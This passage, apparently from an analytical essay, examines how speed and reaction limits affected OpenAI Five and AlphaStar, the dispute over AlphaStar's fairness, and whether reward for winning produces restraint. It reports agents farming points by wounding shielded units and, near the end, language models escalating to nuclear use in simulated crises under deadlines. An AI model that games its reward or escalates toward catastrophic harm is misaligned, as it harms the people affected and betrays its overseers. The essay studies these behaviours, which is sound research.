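AlphaStar's reaction time also has two parts, but only one of them is fixed. In live games, about 110 ms passed between the game producing an observation and carrying out the resulting action. This delay came from the network connection and computation. It was absent in training, so AlphaStar first encountered it when playing people, whereas OpenAI Five had trained with its delay since August 2018 or earlier.

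With each action, AlphaStar also chose how long to wait before observing the game again, and this wait made up the other part of its reaction time. The wait averaged 370 ms and could last several seconds. If something unexpected happened during the wait, AlphaStar didn't observe it until the wait was over.

If every wait lasted exactly 370 ms, an event at a random moment would meet a response after 110 to 480 ms, or 295 ms on average. But the waits varied, and that makes the average reaction slower, because an event is more likely to fall into a long wait than a short one. Suppose nine waits in ten last 200 ms and the tenth lasts 1,900 ms (these numbers are invented, but they average 370). The agent then spends just over half its time in long waits, and its average reaction time is about 650 ms. If w is the length of a wait, the general formula is

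average reaction time = 110 ms + E[w²] / (2E[w]),

where E stands for the average over all waits.

This calculation assumes that events come at random moments. But AlphaStar could choose short waits when trouble seemed likely, so it may have reacted much faster in a fight than its average delay over the whole game suggests. A diagram by Vinyals and colleagues labels the chosen wait as about 200 ms, while their text gives an average of 370 ms. These figures could both be right if most waits were short and a few were very long.

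The cap on actions probably restricted AlphaStar mainly in its busiest moments. At 370 ms per decision, an agent acts about 13 or 14 times in five seconds, well below the limit of 22. It reaches the cap only when its waits average less than about 227 ms over five seconds.

### How fast AlphaStar was in practice

StarCraft II reports effective actions per minute (EPM), its own count of commands after removing redundant ones. This is a better measure than APM for comparing the agent with people, who often press keys repeatedly without changing anything. Vinyals and colleagues published the figures for the October agents and for human players:

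| Race | Player | Average EPM | Level exceeded only 0.1% of the time | Maximum EPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's average action rate is higher than the human average by 3% for Zerg, 5% for Terran and 13% for Protoss, but its peak rates are far lower. The highest human peak was about three times AlphaStar's for Protoss and five times for Zerg.

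The human maximum for Zerg amounts to 69 commands a second, which nobody can produce by pressing keys one at a time. A player probably held down a key and the computer repeated the command. The column for the top 0.1% is less sensitive to such outliers, and its human figures are still between 1.4 and 1.9 times AlphaStar's.

AlphaStar's peaks of 571 to 823 EPM could be consistent with its cap of 264 actions a minute. The cap allows 22 actions in each five-second window, and if the agent used them all within two seconds, its rate during those two seconds would be 660 a minute. The game may also count one AlphaStar action as several commands. Vinyals and colleagues warn that converting between the two counts is not straightforward, and that computers can precisely carry out quite different actions from one step to the next. Korzekwa argues that raw action counts aren't enough to compare AlphaStar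 with people, because they leave out mouse accuracy and the difference between fighting and other tasks.

### Why the developers limited their agents

One reason for the limits was to be able to compare the agents with people. In its January announcement, DeepMind (2019) said that the best earlier StarCraft results had depended on hand-written components, simplified rules or maps, or superhuman capabilities. If a program won by acting faster than any person could, the win would be little evidence that it had planned better than its opponent.

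Vinyals and colleagues also wanted to preserve the game itself. StarCraft's designers expected players to have human hands and eyes, and the researchers argue that removing those constraints "changes the nature of the game". For instance, the Disruptor's slow ball of energy seriously threatens a player who can't move every unit out of its way in time. Building Disruptors, or using any strategy that relied on them, would be nearly pointless against an opponent who always could.

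David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar's interface at DeepMind, developed this argument in a 2020 master's thesis, using chess as an example. With unlimited time per move, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search. If players have only a millionth of a second per move, it becomes a contest in writing fast programs, with hardly any room for planning. The time limit changes what the researcher is studying, even though the pieces and rules stay the same. On this view, winning at games has little value in itself, and an interface is good if what researchers learn from the game carries over to other problems.

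That aim doesn't require copying a human player in every detail. Choi argues that an interface should resemble the human one, be rich enough to express everything the game allows, and let a neural network learn through it. These demands can conflict. Letting AlphaStar select any group of units directly is less human than making it drag a box with a mouse, but it means the network doesn't have to learn a skill unrelated to strategy. Choi found that few researchers had examined such choices. Most papers mentioned the interface only to show that a particular match was fair, and they tended to focus on reaction times.

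OpenAI also wanted to study strategy, but it gave its agent all visible information directly so that the project could concentrate on planning. DeepMind made the October version of AlphaStar choose where to look, because dividing one's attention is part of playing StarCraft well. Both choices are defensible, but they mean that "human-like limits" refers to different things in the two projects.

### Limits on later game-playing agents

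Many recent game-playing agents are large language models, which are usually too slow. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) measured how long several models took to choose one move in simple video games. Gemini 2.0 Flash needed about one second, Gemini 2.5 Pro 28 seconds and DeepSeek Reasoner 166 seconds, while a conventional search program was limited to 0.04 seconds. In the 28 seconds Gemini 2.5 Pro needed for one move, each OpenAI Five hero would have made about 210 decisions. Newer models have since replaced all three language models.

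The simplest remedy is to pause the game while the model thinks, as *GameWorld* (2026) does by default, so that the score reflects the quality of the model's decisions and not their speed. *GameWorld* also has a real-time version, in which the game continues while the model thinks. Its developers caution against comparing scores from the two versions, partly because an agent with the same number of actions plays for longer in the real-time one.

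*The World Won't Wait* (2026) never stops the game in its main test. Until the model answers, its previous command stays in force, so a car that was turning left would keep turning left. The benchmark separates two delays. If the agent observes the game at time t₀, answers at t₁ and its action takes effect at t₂, then

- response latency = t₁ − t₀;
- action age = t₂ − t₀.

The result depends on action age, because the game applies the action to the situation at t₂, which may have changed since the agent observed it. OpenAI Five's action age was four frames, or 133 ms, and AlphaStar's was about 110 ms. The rest of each agent's reaction time passed before it observed the event.

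Other researchers still slow agents down on purpose. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a simple fighting game for research, lets them set the delay, in frames, between choosing an action and carrying it out. Suppose a kick lands 12 frames after it becomes visible. An agent with a delay of 8 frames can block the kick after seeing it, but an agent with a delay of 16 has to guess that it is coming. With no delay the agent reacts perfectly, and with a very long one its play becomes almost random. A reaction limit can thus turn a safe response into a gamble, even if the agent's goal and attitude to risk stay the same.

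*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) imitates human slowness in more detail. It trains agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. A software wrapper around each simulated partner adds a thinking time, a movement delay and a recovery period before the next action. It draws these delays at random, with most close to the typical value and a few much longer, as happens when a person's attention wanders. Each partner has its own typical speeds, taken from the human range. An action must also last at least 80 ms, about the shortest time a person can press a key, and the wrapper hides small changes in speed and direction. OpenAI Five's delay, by comparison, could take only four values, all equally likely.

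Musk's proposed League of Legends match would restrict the AI's vision more severely than either 2019 project did. *TLoL* (2025), a page about building an AI player for the game, quotes his condition that Grok 5 see no more through its camera than a person with 20/20 vision. Grok 5 would view the screen through a physical camera, whereas AlphaStar's camera was a rule about which data the game supplied, and the agent never had to recognise a unit from its picture.

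Musk's limit on speed requires only that reactions and clicks be "no faster than human", without giving numbers. As the two 2019 agents show, that could mean an average or a peak, and any delay from a laboratory reaction time to the much longer reaction time of a player in the middle of a fight. PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports* reports that the champion team T1 replied that it was ready, and that Marc Merrill, co-founder of the game's developer, Riot, offered to discuss the idea. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* described the match as scheduled for 2026, but it still doesn't seem to have taken place.

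## What the limits changed: the fairness dispute and the experiments

DeepMind presented AlphaStar's January 2019 matches as a contest at roughly human speed. The agent had averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and had taken 350 ms on average to act on an observation. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* reported these figures to StarCraft fans as evidence that DeepMind had kept the agent in line with professionals. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". The raw interface showed the agent all visible units on the map at once.

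Many viewers disagreed. If they were right, some of AlphaStar's boldest fights made sense only because it controlled its units better than any person could, and a human player who took the same fights would lose.

### Averages and bursts

Critics first objected that AlphaStar played fastest in the fights that decided games. Irpan (2019) reports that viewers saw the on-screen counter reach 900 and even 1,500 APM. That counter overstates the agent's speed, but five days after its announcement, DeepMind added a note acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both professionals. DeepMind also attributed TLO's high average APM to rapid-fire keys, but did not change its conclusion.

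TLO's average illustrates the second objection, that people pad their APM with repeated clicks that do nothing. AlphaStar had picked up some of this habit from human replays. The critic Pietikäinen, whose article Boing Boing summarised, suspected that DeepMind had set such a loose cap because AlphaStar could not unlearn the useless clicks, so a strict cap would have left too few actions for useful commands. That is a guess about DeepMind's motives, but the October rule did remove the problem by counting only non-duplicate actions.

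The third objection was that an action by AlphaStar accomplished more than a human one. The agent selected units directly, never misclicked, and didn't have to use actions to move a camera. DeepMind replied that its agents had shifted their attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much as MaNa and TLO did. But each shift takes a person time and usually an action, while the January agents needed neither. Irpan gives the example of a game in which AlphaStar began building detectors the moment MaNa's invisible Dark Templars came into range. A person has to notice a faint shimmer on the screen, while AlphaStar received data listing a cloaked unit and its position.

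MaNa agreed with the critics about why he lost. He thought that unit control was the best part of AlphaStar's play, that the games had contained few crucial decisions, and that AlphaStar had won them through mechanics.

A good reply to all this is that speed alone had never been enough for earlier StarCraft programs. Irpan also points out that controlling units well requires many quick judgments about when to advance and when to pull back, and was impressed by AlphaStar's judgment. Some experienced players went further, arguing that professionals can move their fingers fast enough but can't decide fast enough, so quick and accurate control is a form of skill.

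Irpan thought people were angry because DeepMind had broken an implied promise. Viewers heard that the agent was within human limits and expected it to play like a very good professional, but then saw it do something no professional could do. Irpan suspected that nobody would have minded if AlphaStar had openly used thousands of APM throughout.

### Measuring speed in combat

In September 2019, Korzekwa tried to settle the matter for AI Impacts, a group that studies the progress of AI. He started with AlphaStar's second game against MaNa. Over five-second periods, MaNa's peak was 615 APM and AlphaStar's was 495. This seems to favour DeepMind's account, but MaNa reached his peak early in the game, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the fight that probably won it the game.

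To compare like with like, Korzekwa needed to know how fast people act in combat. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and found 15 usable tournament replays. For each player, he recorded the three highest five-second peaks, along with two to four periods of fighting, and judged by eye whether the player was mainly fighting at the time. He did the same for AlphaStar's five December games against MaNa. The right-hand column below converts his rates into actions per five seconds, the period that DeepMind's caps used:

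| | APM over five seconds | Actions in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' common peaks outside combat | 550–600 | 46–50 |
| Professionals' usual peaks in combat | 200–350 | 17–29 |
| The most he could confidently credit to any professional in combat | 400–450 | 33–38 |
| AlphaStar's lowest peak in a win over MaNa | just under 500 | about 41 |

AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and it averaged over 500 for more than five seconds on six. Korzekwa found no wasted clicks in these bursts. One professional won a game in which his highest recorded APM in combat was only 215. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the result and was probably the main reason it won, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed.

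These figures also suggest a flaw in the January cap. DeepMind based its limits on human statistics, and a fast professional does reach about 50 actions in five seconds, but does so while ordering new units or warming up their fingers. Korzekwa describes a ten-second burst of 600 APM by Serral in which about a third of the actions came from holding down a key. AlphaStar could use the same allowance for aimed commands in a fight.

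Korzekwa lists several weaknesses in his method. He is not an expert player, and his decisions about what counted as combat were subjective. His software could misplace events by a few seconds, which matters because each period lasts only five seconds. The players' names came from a small number of people. The fastest human "combat" periods also tended to include orders to buildings at home, so the human figure for fighting alone may be lower than the figure in the table. The gap between AlphaStar and the professionals is probably too wide for these errors to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

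He also surveyed friends, colleagues and members of a Facebook group. The 20 people who gave usable answers rated AlphaStar's peak speed and its ability to play without moving the camera as the two most important reasons for MaNa's defeat. The survey is evidence only of what this small group believed.

### Stricter rules and a professional's approval

By the summer of 2019, DeepMind had tightened the cap. In replays of suspected AlphaStar games, Korzekwa found peaks of at most 380 APM, and these did not occur in combat. The rule DeepMind eventually published, 22 actions in five seconds, falls within the 17 to 29 he had found for professionals in combat. The comparison is only approximate, because 380 APM is about 32 actions in five seconds, which is more than the published rule allows. Either his software counted actions differently from DeepMind or the rule was still changing that summer.

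DeepMind described the October version as playing under "professionally approved conditions". The approval came from TLO, whose statement appears in the methods section of the paper by Vinyals and colleagues. TLO wrote that the limits made AlphaStar feel very different from the January version. He called its control excellent and precise but said it did not feel superhuman, "certainly not on a level that a human couldn't theoretically achieve". He found AlphaStar better than people in some ways and worse in others, and very fair overall.

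TLO was well placed to judge, since he had lost five games to the earlier version. But he was not independent, because he co-authored the paper and advised DeepMind on the limits. The standard of what a human could theoretically achieve is also generous, because a person might manage one perfect fight and never repeat it.

The stricter version was strong but did not dominate professionals. To check their rating method, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to TLO's 200 most recent games and got 6,334. The best October agent, which played Protoss, was rated 6,275. DeepMind had estimated the agents that beat MaNa at nearly 7,000, but that estimate came from games between programs. The cap may not explain the whole difference, because the October version also had to use a camera and the league had to train agents for every race.

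### Two purposes of a cap

A cap can achieve either of two aims, a fair comparison with people or a contest that strategy decides, without achieving the other.

A limit can force an agent to rely on strategy without making the contest fair. Suppose an agent could take only 60 actions a minute but saw the whole map and never misclicked. It would be far slower than a professional but superhuman in vision and accuracy, so the result of a match against it would be hard to interpret. Yet it could not rescue twenty Stalkers one at a time, and would need a better plan. A half-second delay on every order would have a similar effect, since many units would die before the order to retreat arrived. The January cap, by contrast, was nominally similar to human speed but still let AlphaStar win with control that no human had.

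In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), Canaan, Salge and colleagues argue that the first aim is unattainable because programs differ from people, and from one another, in too many ways for any game to compare them completely fairly. They also cite a writer named Huang, who rejected the complaint about AlphaStar's control altogether. Huang argued that DeepMind wanted methods for solving real problems, and that such methods should find strategies suited to the agent's own advantages.

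Huang's argument is sound as a defence of the learning method, but it doesn't establish whether AlphaStar had discovered better strategy. Irpan proposed testing this with tighter limits. If relying on Stalker control had kept AlphaStar from learning stronger strategies, the tighter limits should force it to learn something new. If it could win under those limits without changing, that would also be useful to know.

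### Training with more and fewer actions

Vinyals and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. They trained agents under different caps, set as percentages of the October limit, and rated them against a common set of test opponents. On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "elite" opponent scores 603. The middle column gives the approximate number of actions that each cap allows:

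| Cap, relative to the October limit | Actions in five seconds | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| no cap | no limit | 1,392 |

Halving the cap to 11 actions in five seconds made practically no difference, with the agent losing only four points. The October agents had averaged 13 or 14 actions in the same time, so the lower cap ruled out some ordinary actions as well as the fastest bursts. Even an agent limited to about one action every two seconds was far stronger than the built-in opponent. In these tests at least, much of AlphaStar's strength did not depend on speed.

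Surprisingly, the bottom of the table shows that doubling the cap lowered the agent's rating by 129 points and removing it lowered the rating by 148. An agent 148 points ahead wins about 59% of games by the formula that Vinyals and colleagues give for their ratings, and about 70% by the standard Elo formula. The 200% cap is close to the January limit of 50 actions in five seconds.

Allowing faster play should not make the best possible agent weaker, because it could still choose to play slowly. So the drop must come from what the agents learned in the training they had. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the freer agents may have focused more on refining their micro than on learning varied strategies. This is plausible because slightly better control wins a few more fights immediately, while a new strategy usually loses until the agent has learned to carry it out. An agent that can act faster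 also has more small improvements in control to find, so it can keep improving for longer without trying anything new.

But they offer this only as a possibility and don't report how varied these agents' strategies were. At least two other explanations are possible. Each agent trained for 10 billion steps, and each step is one decision, so if the freer agents made more decisions per game, they played fewer games. The freer agents also practised against equally fast copies of themselves, while the test opponents came from other training runs and presumably acted under the normal cap. Some of what the freer agents learned may have been useless against slower opponents.

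The experiment was also small. Like the tests of the league, it used only one map and one match-up, and it had no exploiters. Its 10 billion steps would take a little over two days at the speed of the full training run, while the final agents trained for 44 days. With more time, the freer agents might have caught up. Vinyals and colleagues estimated each rating from 11,000 games, which makes the ratings precise but doesn't show whether a second training run would have produced an equally strong agent.

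We also can't tell from the ratings why MaNa lost, because all the test opponents were programs. Fast control may be much more useful against people, who can't watch three fronts at once, so an agent could be weaker than its capped version against programs and still be harder for a professional to beat.

The experiment measured only strength, which is its biggest gap on the question of aggression. Readers can't tell from the ratings whether the agents with fewer actions attacked later, chose safer fights or simply lost more units. The ratings support the claim that AlphaStar did not need more speed than its cap allowed, but not the claim that the cap made it more careful.

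### What the camera cost

Vinyals and colleagues also compared agents with and without the camera interface. Agents that had to use the camera beat the built-in elite opponent in 87% of games, while those that saw everything at once won 96%.

These agents had only imitated human games, however, whereas DeepMind's January comparison included reinforcement learning. DeepMind trained one agent with the camera and one without for seven days, and the agent with the camera became almost as strong as the other, passing 7,000 on DeepMind's internal rating. So further training may recover most of the strength lost by using the camera, at least against other agents. Neither comparison recorded how often the agents attacked or on how many fronts.

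### Slower reactions and instant interrupts

In July 2018, OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's reaction time from 80 to 200 ms and reported no evidence that its play had changed. OpenAI said the agent's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes. It published no measurements with these statements.

People who watched the games in August got a different impression. One human player chose Axe, a hero who can teleport next to his enemies and force them to attack him. The plan was to catch several of the agent's heroes at once. According to Irpan, it failed because every time Axe arrived, OpenAI Five instantly cast Hex, a spell that briefly makes a hero harmless. A spectator in the Reddit discussion of the OpenAI Five Benchmark also described enemies being hexed before a trained person could have registered what was happening. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike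 Cook, who noted that a 200 ms reaction time is comparable to a human's in theory, but that the agent interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

OpenAI and the spectators could both be right. Suppose, for illustration, that Axe needs 400 ms after he arrives to cast his spell. An agent that reacts in 80 ms would stop him every time, and so would one that reacts in 167 to 267 ms, the range of the final OpenAI Five, so a viewer would see no change when the agent was slowed. A person who needs 450 ms to notice Axe, pick the right spell and click on him would always be too late.

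The interrupts affected how risky the agent's style was. Five heroes standing close together are an ideal target for Axe, but if one of them can always stop him in time, grouping up to attack a tower is much safer than it would be for a human team.

### How control changes the risk

Suppose a StarCraft game is even, and an agent can attack or stay at home. If it stays at home, its chance of winning the game remains 50%. If it attacks and wins the fight, the chance rises to 75%, and if it loses the fight, the chance falls to 25%. With fast control the agent wins this fight 70% of the time, and with slow control 40%. (All these numbers are invented.) Its chance of winning the game if it attacks is then:

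- with fast control, 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%;
- with slow control, 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 25% = 45%.

With the same armies, terrain and opponent, the fast agent gains ten percentage points by attacking, while the slow one loses five. A cap on actions can therefore make an otherwise sound attack reckless.

A cap doesn't necessarily change the right decision, though. Suppose rescuing damaged units raises the chance of winning a fight from 40% to 70%, in proportion to the share of rescues the agent has enough actions to make. If attacking is worthwhile when the agent wins more than half the time, it needs to make more than a third of the rescues. The attack is still worthwhile under a cap that allows half of them, which gives a 55% chance of winning, but it becomes a mistake if the cap allows only a quarter, because the chance falls to 47.5%.

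In self-play, an action cap slows the defender as well as the attacker. If defending against a rush takes more actions than carrying it out, a strict cap could make rushing more attractive. Similarly, a slower OpenAI Five might have been easier to ambush, and both teams in its training games might then have learned to ambush more. A cap can therefore make agents bolder or more cautious, depending on whether attacking or defending needs speed more.

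### Training under a cap and adding one later

An agent that trains under a cap learns what its attacks are worth at that speed. In the example above, a slow agent that attacks wins 45% of its games when it could have won 50% by staying at home, so training makes the attack less likely. An agent that trained at full speed and has stopped learning still attacks as if it would win 70% of the fights. The table gives the chance of winning the game for each combination:

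| | Plays at full speed | Plays under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at full speed | attacks, 60% | attacks, 45% |
| Trained under the cap | stays at home, 50% | stays at home, 50% |

The agent in the top right is reckless because its habits no longer suit its abilities. The same mismatch makes the agent in the bottom left too timid, even though it could win 60% of the time by attacking. A real test would train agents both ways, play each at both speeds, and count the fights they started as well as the games they won.

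Berner and colleagues kept training the same OpenAI Five network after slowing its reactions, so it had the chance to adapt. The October AlphaStar also trained under its action cap.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of adding a cap after training by applying different action limits to the agent that had only imitated people and having it play against itself. The October limit did not reduce its performance, as one would expect of an agent that had learned to act at about human speed and did not rely on bursts of rapid actions. The test doesn't show how the limit would have affected the January agents, which had learned through reinforcement learning under a much looser cap.

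AlphaStar trained without the 110 ms delay of its live games, so some of its fights against people may also have gone slightly worse than similar fights in training. But Vinyals and colleagues don't separate the effect of this delay from the effects of the other differences between training and live play, including the human opponents.

Vinyals said in January 2019 that early DeepMind agents trained with very low APM did not micro at all. They had evidently adapted to the limit by no longer controlling units individually, though he did not say whether they also attacked less.

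Aggression can work without superhuman reactions, at least in a simpler game. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested aggressive, balanced and defensive agents in one-on-one fights in Blade & Soul. The developers delayed the agents' decisions by 230 ms on average, the typical reaction time of the game's professionals. Against professionals, the aggressive agent won 11 of 12 fights, the balanced one 5 of 12 and the defensive one 5 of 10. There were few fights, and all of them used a character class suited to close combat, which may have favoured attacking.

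## Whether the agents held back more than winning required

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar sometimes turned down fights, left actions unused and ignored abilities their developers had given them. In each case, the agent could have been holding back more than winning required, or the behaviour might have come from caution, an imposed limit or a lack of skill.

### Holding back for ordinary reasons

OpenAI Five avoided fights when it was behind, which helps a team win because the richer team wins most fights. This caution did not come from a general reluctance to fight, since the agent pressed hard in good positions and attacked even with nearly dead heroes when it estimated that the risk was worth taking.

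The penalties for dying and losing health could have produced something closer to restraint. If sacrificing a hero slightly raised the team's chance of winning, but by too little to make up for the lost points, the agent would learn to keep the hero alive and win slightly less often. This caution would come from the points OpenAI attached to survival rather than from concern for the heroes. OpenAI also built caution into its hero-selection program, which assumed that the opponent would always make the most damaging reply and picked the hero that did best in that case.

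AlphaStar's peak action rate was low because of an imposed limit. On average, the agent used only 13 or 14 of the 22 actions it was allowed in five seconds. It learned both what to do and when to act from human replays, so a fairly human pace is to be expected. Agents trained with half the allowance were practically as strong, so using the remaining actions probably would have added little strength.

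OpenAI Five never learned to use its option to time actions to the exact frame. It played better without the option, so it gave up no advantage that it knew how to use. Berner and colleagues describe a more general form of this failure. When they gave the agent control of a new action, it sometimes quickly learned never to take it, and so never discovered the rare situations in which the action would have helped. The agent wasn't restraining itself in these cases, though it can look that way, because it had never learned how useful the action was.

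### The abilities AlphaStar left unused

AlphaStar seems not to have exploited two abilities that people lack: selecting any group of units anywhere, and aiming precisely outside the camera view. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the human prior. As support, they cite TLO's statement, which calls the agent fair and free of unrealistic capabilities but doesn't discuss these two abilities. They don't report how often the agent used them.

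Their explanation is plausible. People can't easily do these things, so the policy that imitated people would rarely do them either, and later training penalised AlphaStar for departing from that policy. A simplified model with a single decision shows how such a penalty can preserve a habit. Let π₀(a) be the imitating policy's probability of choosing an action a, let Q(a) be the expected reward for that action, and let β be the strength of the penalty. If the agent maximises its expected reward minus β times its divergence from the imitating policy, the best probability for each action is proportional to

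π₀(a) × e^(Q(a)/β).

Suppose the imitating policy uses an ability once in 1,000 opportunities, and β is 0.02 (both numbers are invented). AlphaStar's reward runs from −1 to +1, so each percentage point of winning chance adds 0.02 to the expected reward.

| How much the ability raises the chance of winning | How often the agent uses it |
|---|---|
| not at all | 0.1% |
| 1 percentage point | 0.3% |
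| 2 percentage points | 0.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 13% |
| 10 percentage points | 96% |

An agent trained this way takes large advantages but passes up small ones. Selecting distant units more conveniently in any single decision probably raises the chance of winning by far less than one percentage point, so the agent could easily keep its old habit.

If these abilities would have helped AlphaStar win, it gave up an advantage that had no downside. But it learned this habit by imitation, and the developers' penalty kept it in place. AlphaStar may not have won fewer games overall, since the same penalty made the agents in DeepMind's tests much stronger.

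The published record therefore contains no clear case of restraint that arose from training on outcomes alone. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, because neither developer reports testing for it and no later study seems to have looked for it.

### Why a reward for winning should not produce restraint

There is also a theoretical reason to expect none. Suppose two plans each win 90% of the time, but one of them destroys twenty more enemy units. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, both plans earn 0.9 on average. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the average push toward an action a is proportional to

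π(a) × (Q(a) − V),

where π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses the action, Q(a) is the action's expected reward and V is the average over all the available actions. With two equally good plans, Q(a) − V is zero for both. Training doesn't favour the gentler plan, or the more destructive one.

If the gentler plan wins only 89% of the time, its Q is below the average and training gradually makes it rarer. But noise in training can hide a difference this small, so a habit that barely lowers the win rate could persist by chance.

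Both training programs also included an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the agent's choices varied. If two plans are otherwise equal, this bonus pushes the agent toward choosing each half the time. The argument therefore implies that the agent will be indifferent between them and will often choose the gentler one by chance.

A similar problem occurs when developers train language models on questions with checkable answers. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this training encourages models to guess when they are uncertain. One remedy, which it credits to Damani and colleagues (2025), is to have the model state its confidence and to add a separate reward for getting that confidence right.

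### What could break the tie

The equal-reward argument assumes that only winning counts, which was not quite true of either agent. OpenAI Five's shaped reward could differ between two plans with the same chance of winning. Suppose that 40 minutes into a game, a team is certain to win and can either finish immediately or spend another minute killing enemy heroes as they return. The five heroes together receive 25 points for winning, and with a horizon of 840 seconds, a minute's delay reduces the value of those points by about 1.7. A kill that brings 300 gold is worth roughly 0.3 points to the team at that stage, leaving out health and experience, so the team would need about six kills in that minute to make up for the delay. OpenAI Five therefore had a reason to finish promptly, and a viewer could easily mistake a prompt finish for mercy.

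AlphaStar's reward had no discount, so a certain win earned the same now or ten minutes later. When two actions were equally good, the penalty for departing from the human-imitating policy was lowest if AlphaStar chose between them in the same proportions as that policy did. If human players usually spared something they could safely have destroyed, AlphaStar could have kept that habit. But its training replays came from people trying to win, so they may have contained little of this restraint.

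Opponents who punish recklessness don't change the argument much. If an exploiter keeps winning with a surprise attack, the main agent learns to scout and defend because doing so raises its chance of winning. An opponent has no reason to repay restraint in a two-sided game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Holding back can be good strategy when there are more players, because two of them can both gain by leaving each other alone.

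A more technical challenge is that the learning rule itself can favor safe actions. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied a simple algorithm called ε-greedy, which usually picks the action with the best average result so far and sometimes picks at random. Suppose one lever always pays 0 and another pays +1 or −1 with equal chances. Both are worth the same on average, but under fairly broad conditions the algorithm ends up choosing the safe lever almost every time.

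This happens because the algorithm corrects low estimates more slowly than high ones. After a few losses on the risky lever, the algorithm rarely pulls it and so collects little evidence to raise its estimate, whereas a few wins lead to frequent pulls that soon bring the estimate back down. The algorithm can therefore avoid the risky lever for a while even if that lever pays more on average. Haupt and Narayanan remove the bias by giving more weight to results from actions the algorithm was unlikely to choose, or by adding some optimism about actions it has seldom tried.

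Something similar may happen in neural networks. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Delétang and colleagues trained five agents, each with a different intended attitude to risk, to choose between a guaranteed reward and a gamble. The agent meant to be risk-neutral was slightly cautious, and the researchers suspect that random exploration during training caused this.

These results probably don't support the idea that a reward for winning produces restraint. They come from simple choices between rewards, and neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar used ε-greedy exploration. If only the final result counts, two plans with the same chance of winning also have the same spread in their rewards, so a preference for predictable rewards wouldn't favour either plan. OpenAI Five's points could differ in spread, so this preference might have affected it. But it would favour an aggressive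 plan with predictable results over a gentler plan with unpredictable ones.

### Does skill make an agent careful?

OpenAI Five started out seeking large fights and later chose them more carefully, and risky rushes fell out of use in AlphaStar's January league. One encouraging reading of these changes is that the agents judged risk better as they became more skilled. An accident is a result the agent was trying to avoid, so a more capable agent should have fewer accidents.

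A less encouraging reading is that the agents became careful only about losing games or points, and would disregard anything the score left out. In a small example of this, Samvelyan's StarCraft agents kept wounding the same shielded units for points, and more skill would presumably have made them better at doing so.

The two readings are compatible as long as the score covers everything that matters. All the evidence that the agents grew more careful concerns things that helped them win or earned them points, such as keeping an army alive. It doesn't show whether they took care with anything else, and the equal-reward argument is a reason not to expect that they did.

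Developers could test whether better control makes agents more careful in general by putting harmless animals, which have no value to either side, on a StarCraft map where the agents can see them. If it does, fewer animals should die in the crossfire as training goes on. If the agents instead act only to win, they should stop shooting the animals when doing so wastes time, but kill more of them when the best line of attack runs through a herd.

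A sceptic might object that these games can hardly show restraint. Lost units harm nobody and a defeat affects only that game, so choosing to sacrifice or save twenty Stalkers is neither cruel nor kind. OpenAI Five learned from random play, and nothing in its training indicated that its heroes were supposed to represent living beings.

The objection is right that destroying units in a game harms no one, but the test doesn't need real harm. It checks whether training produces a stable preference that the reward didn't reinforce, and destroyed units work as well as any other measure. If an agent consistently chose the less destructive of two equally good plans, and neither human data nor hand-written penalties could explain the choice, that would be evidence against the equal-reward argument.

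The objection is stronger against alarming conclusions, because if an agent destroys every building in StarCraft, that is little evidence of how an agent that understood harm would behave.

### Language models in competitive games

Language models learn from human text, which includes writing about harm, and their developers then train them further, partly on people's judgements of their answers. They usually haven't been trained to win the game a researcher gives them, so their play can't directly test what a reward for winning produces, but it can show whether restraint comes from other sources.

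*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) contains the best candidate so far for an agent that held back more than winning required. It describes 21 simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. Its typical highest level of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000.

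In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 noted in its written reasoning that opponents were exploiting its restraint, but it kept holding back. When it played against itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory throughout. Even when it used nuclear weapons under a deadline, it tried to limit the strikes to military targets. Payne suspects this restraint came from training on human feedback, which may have rewarded the model for avoiding aggressive answers, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

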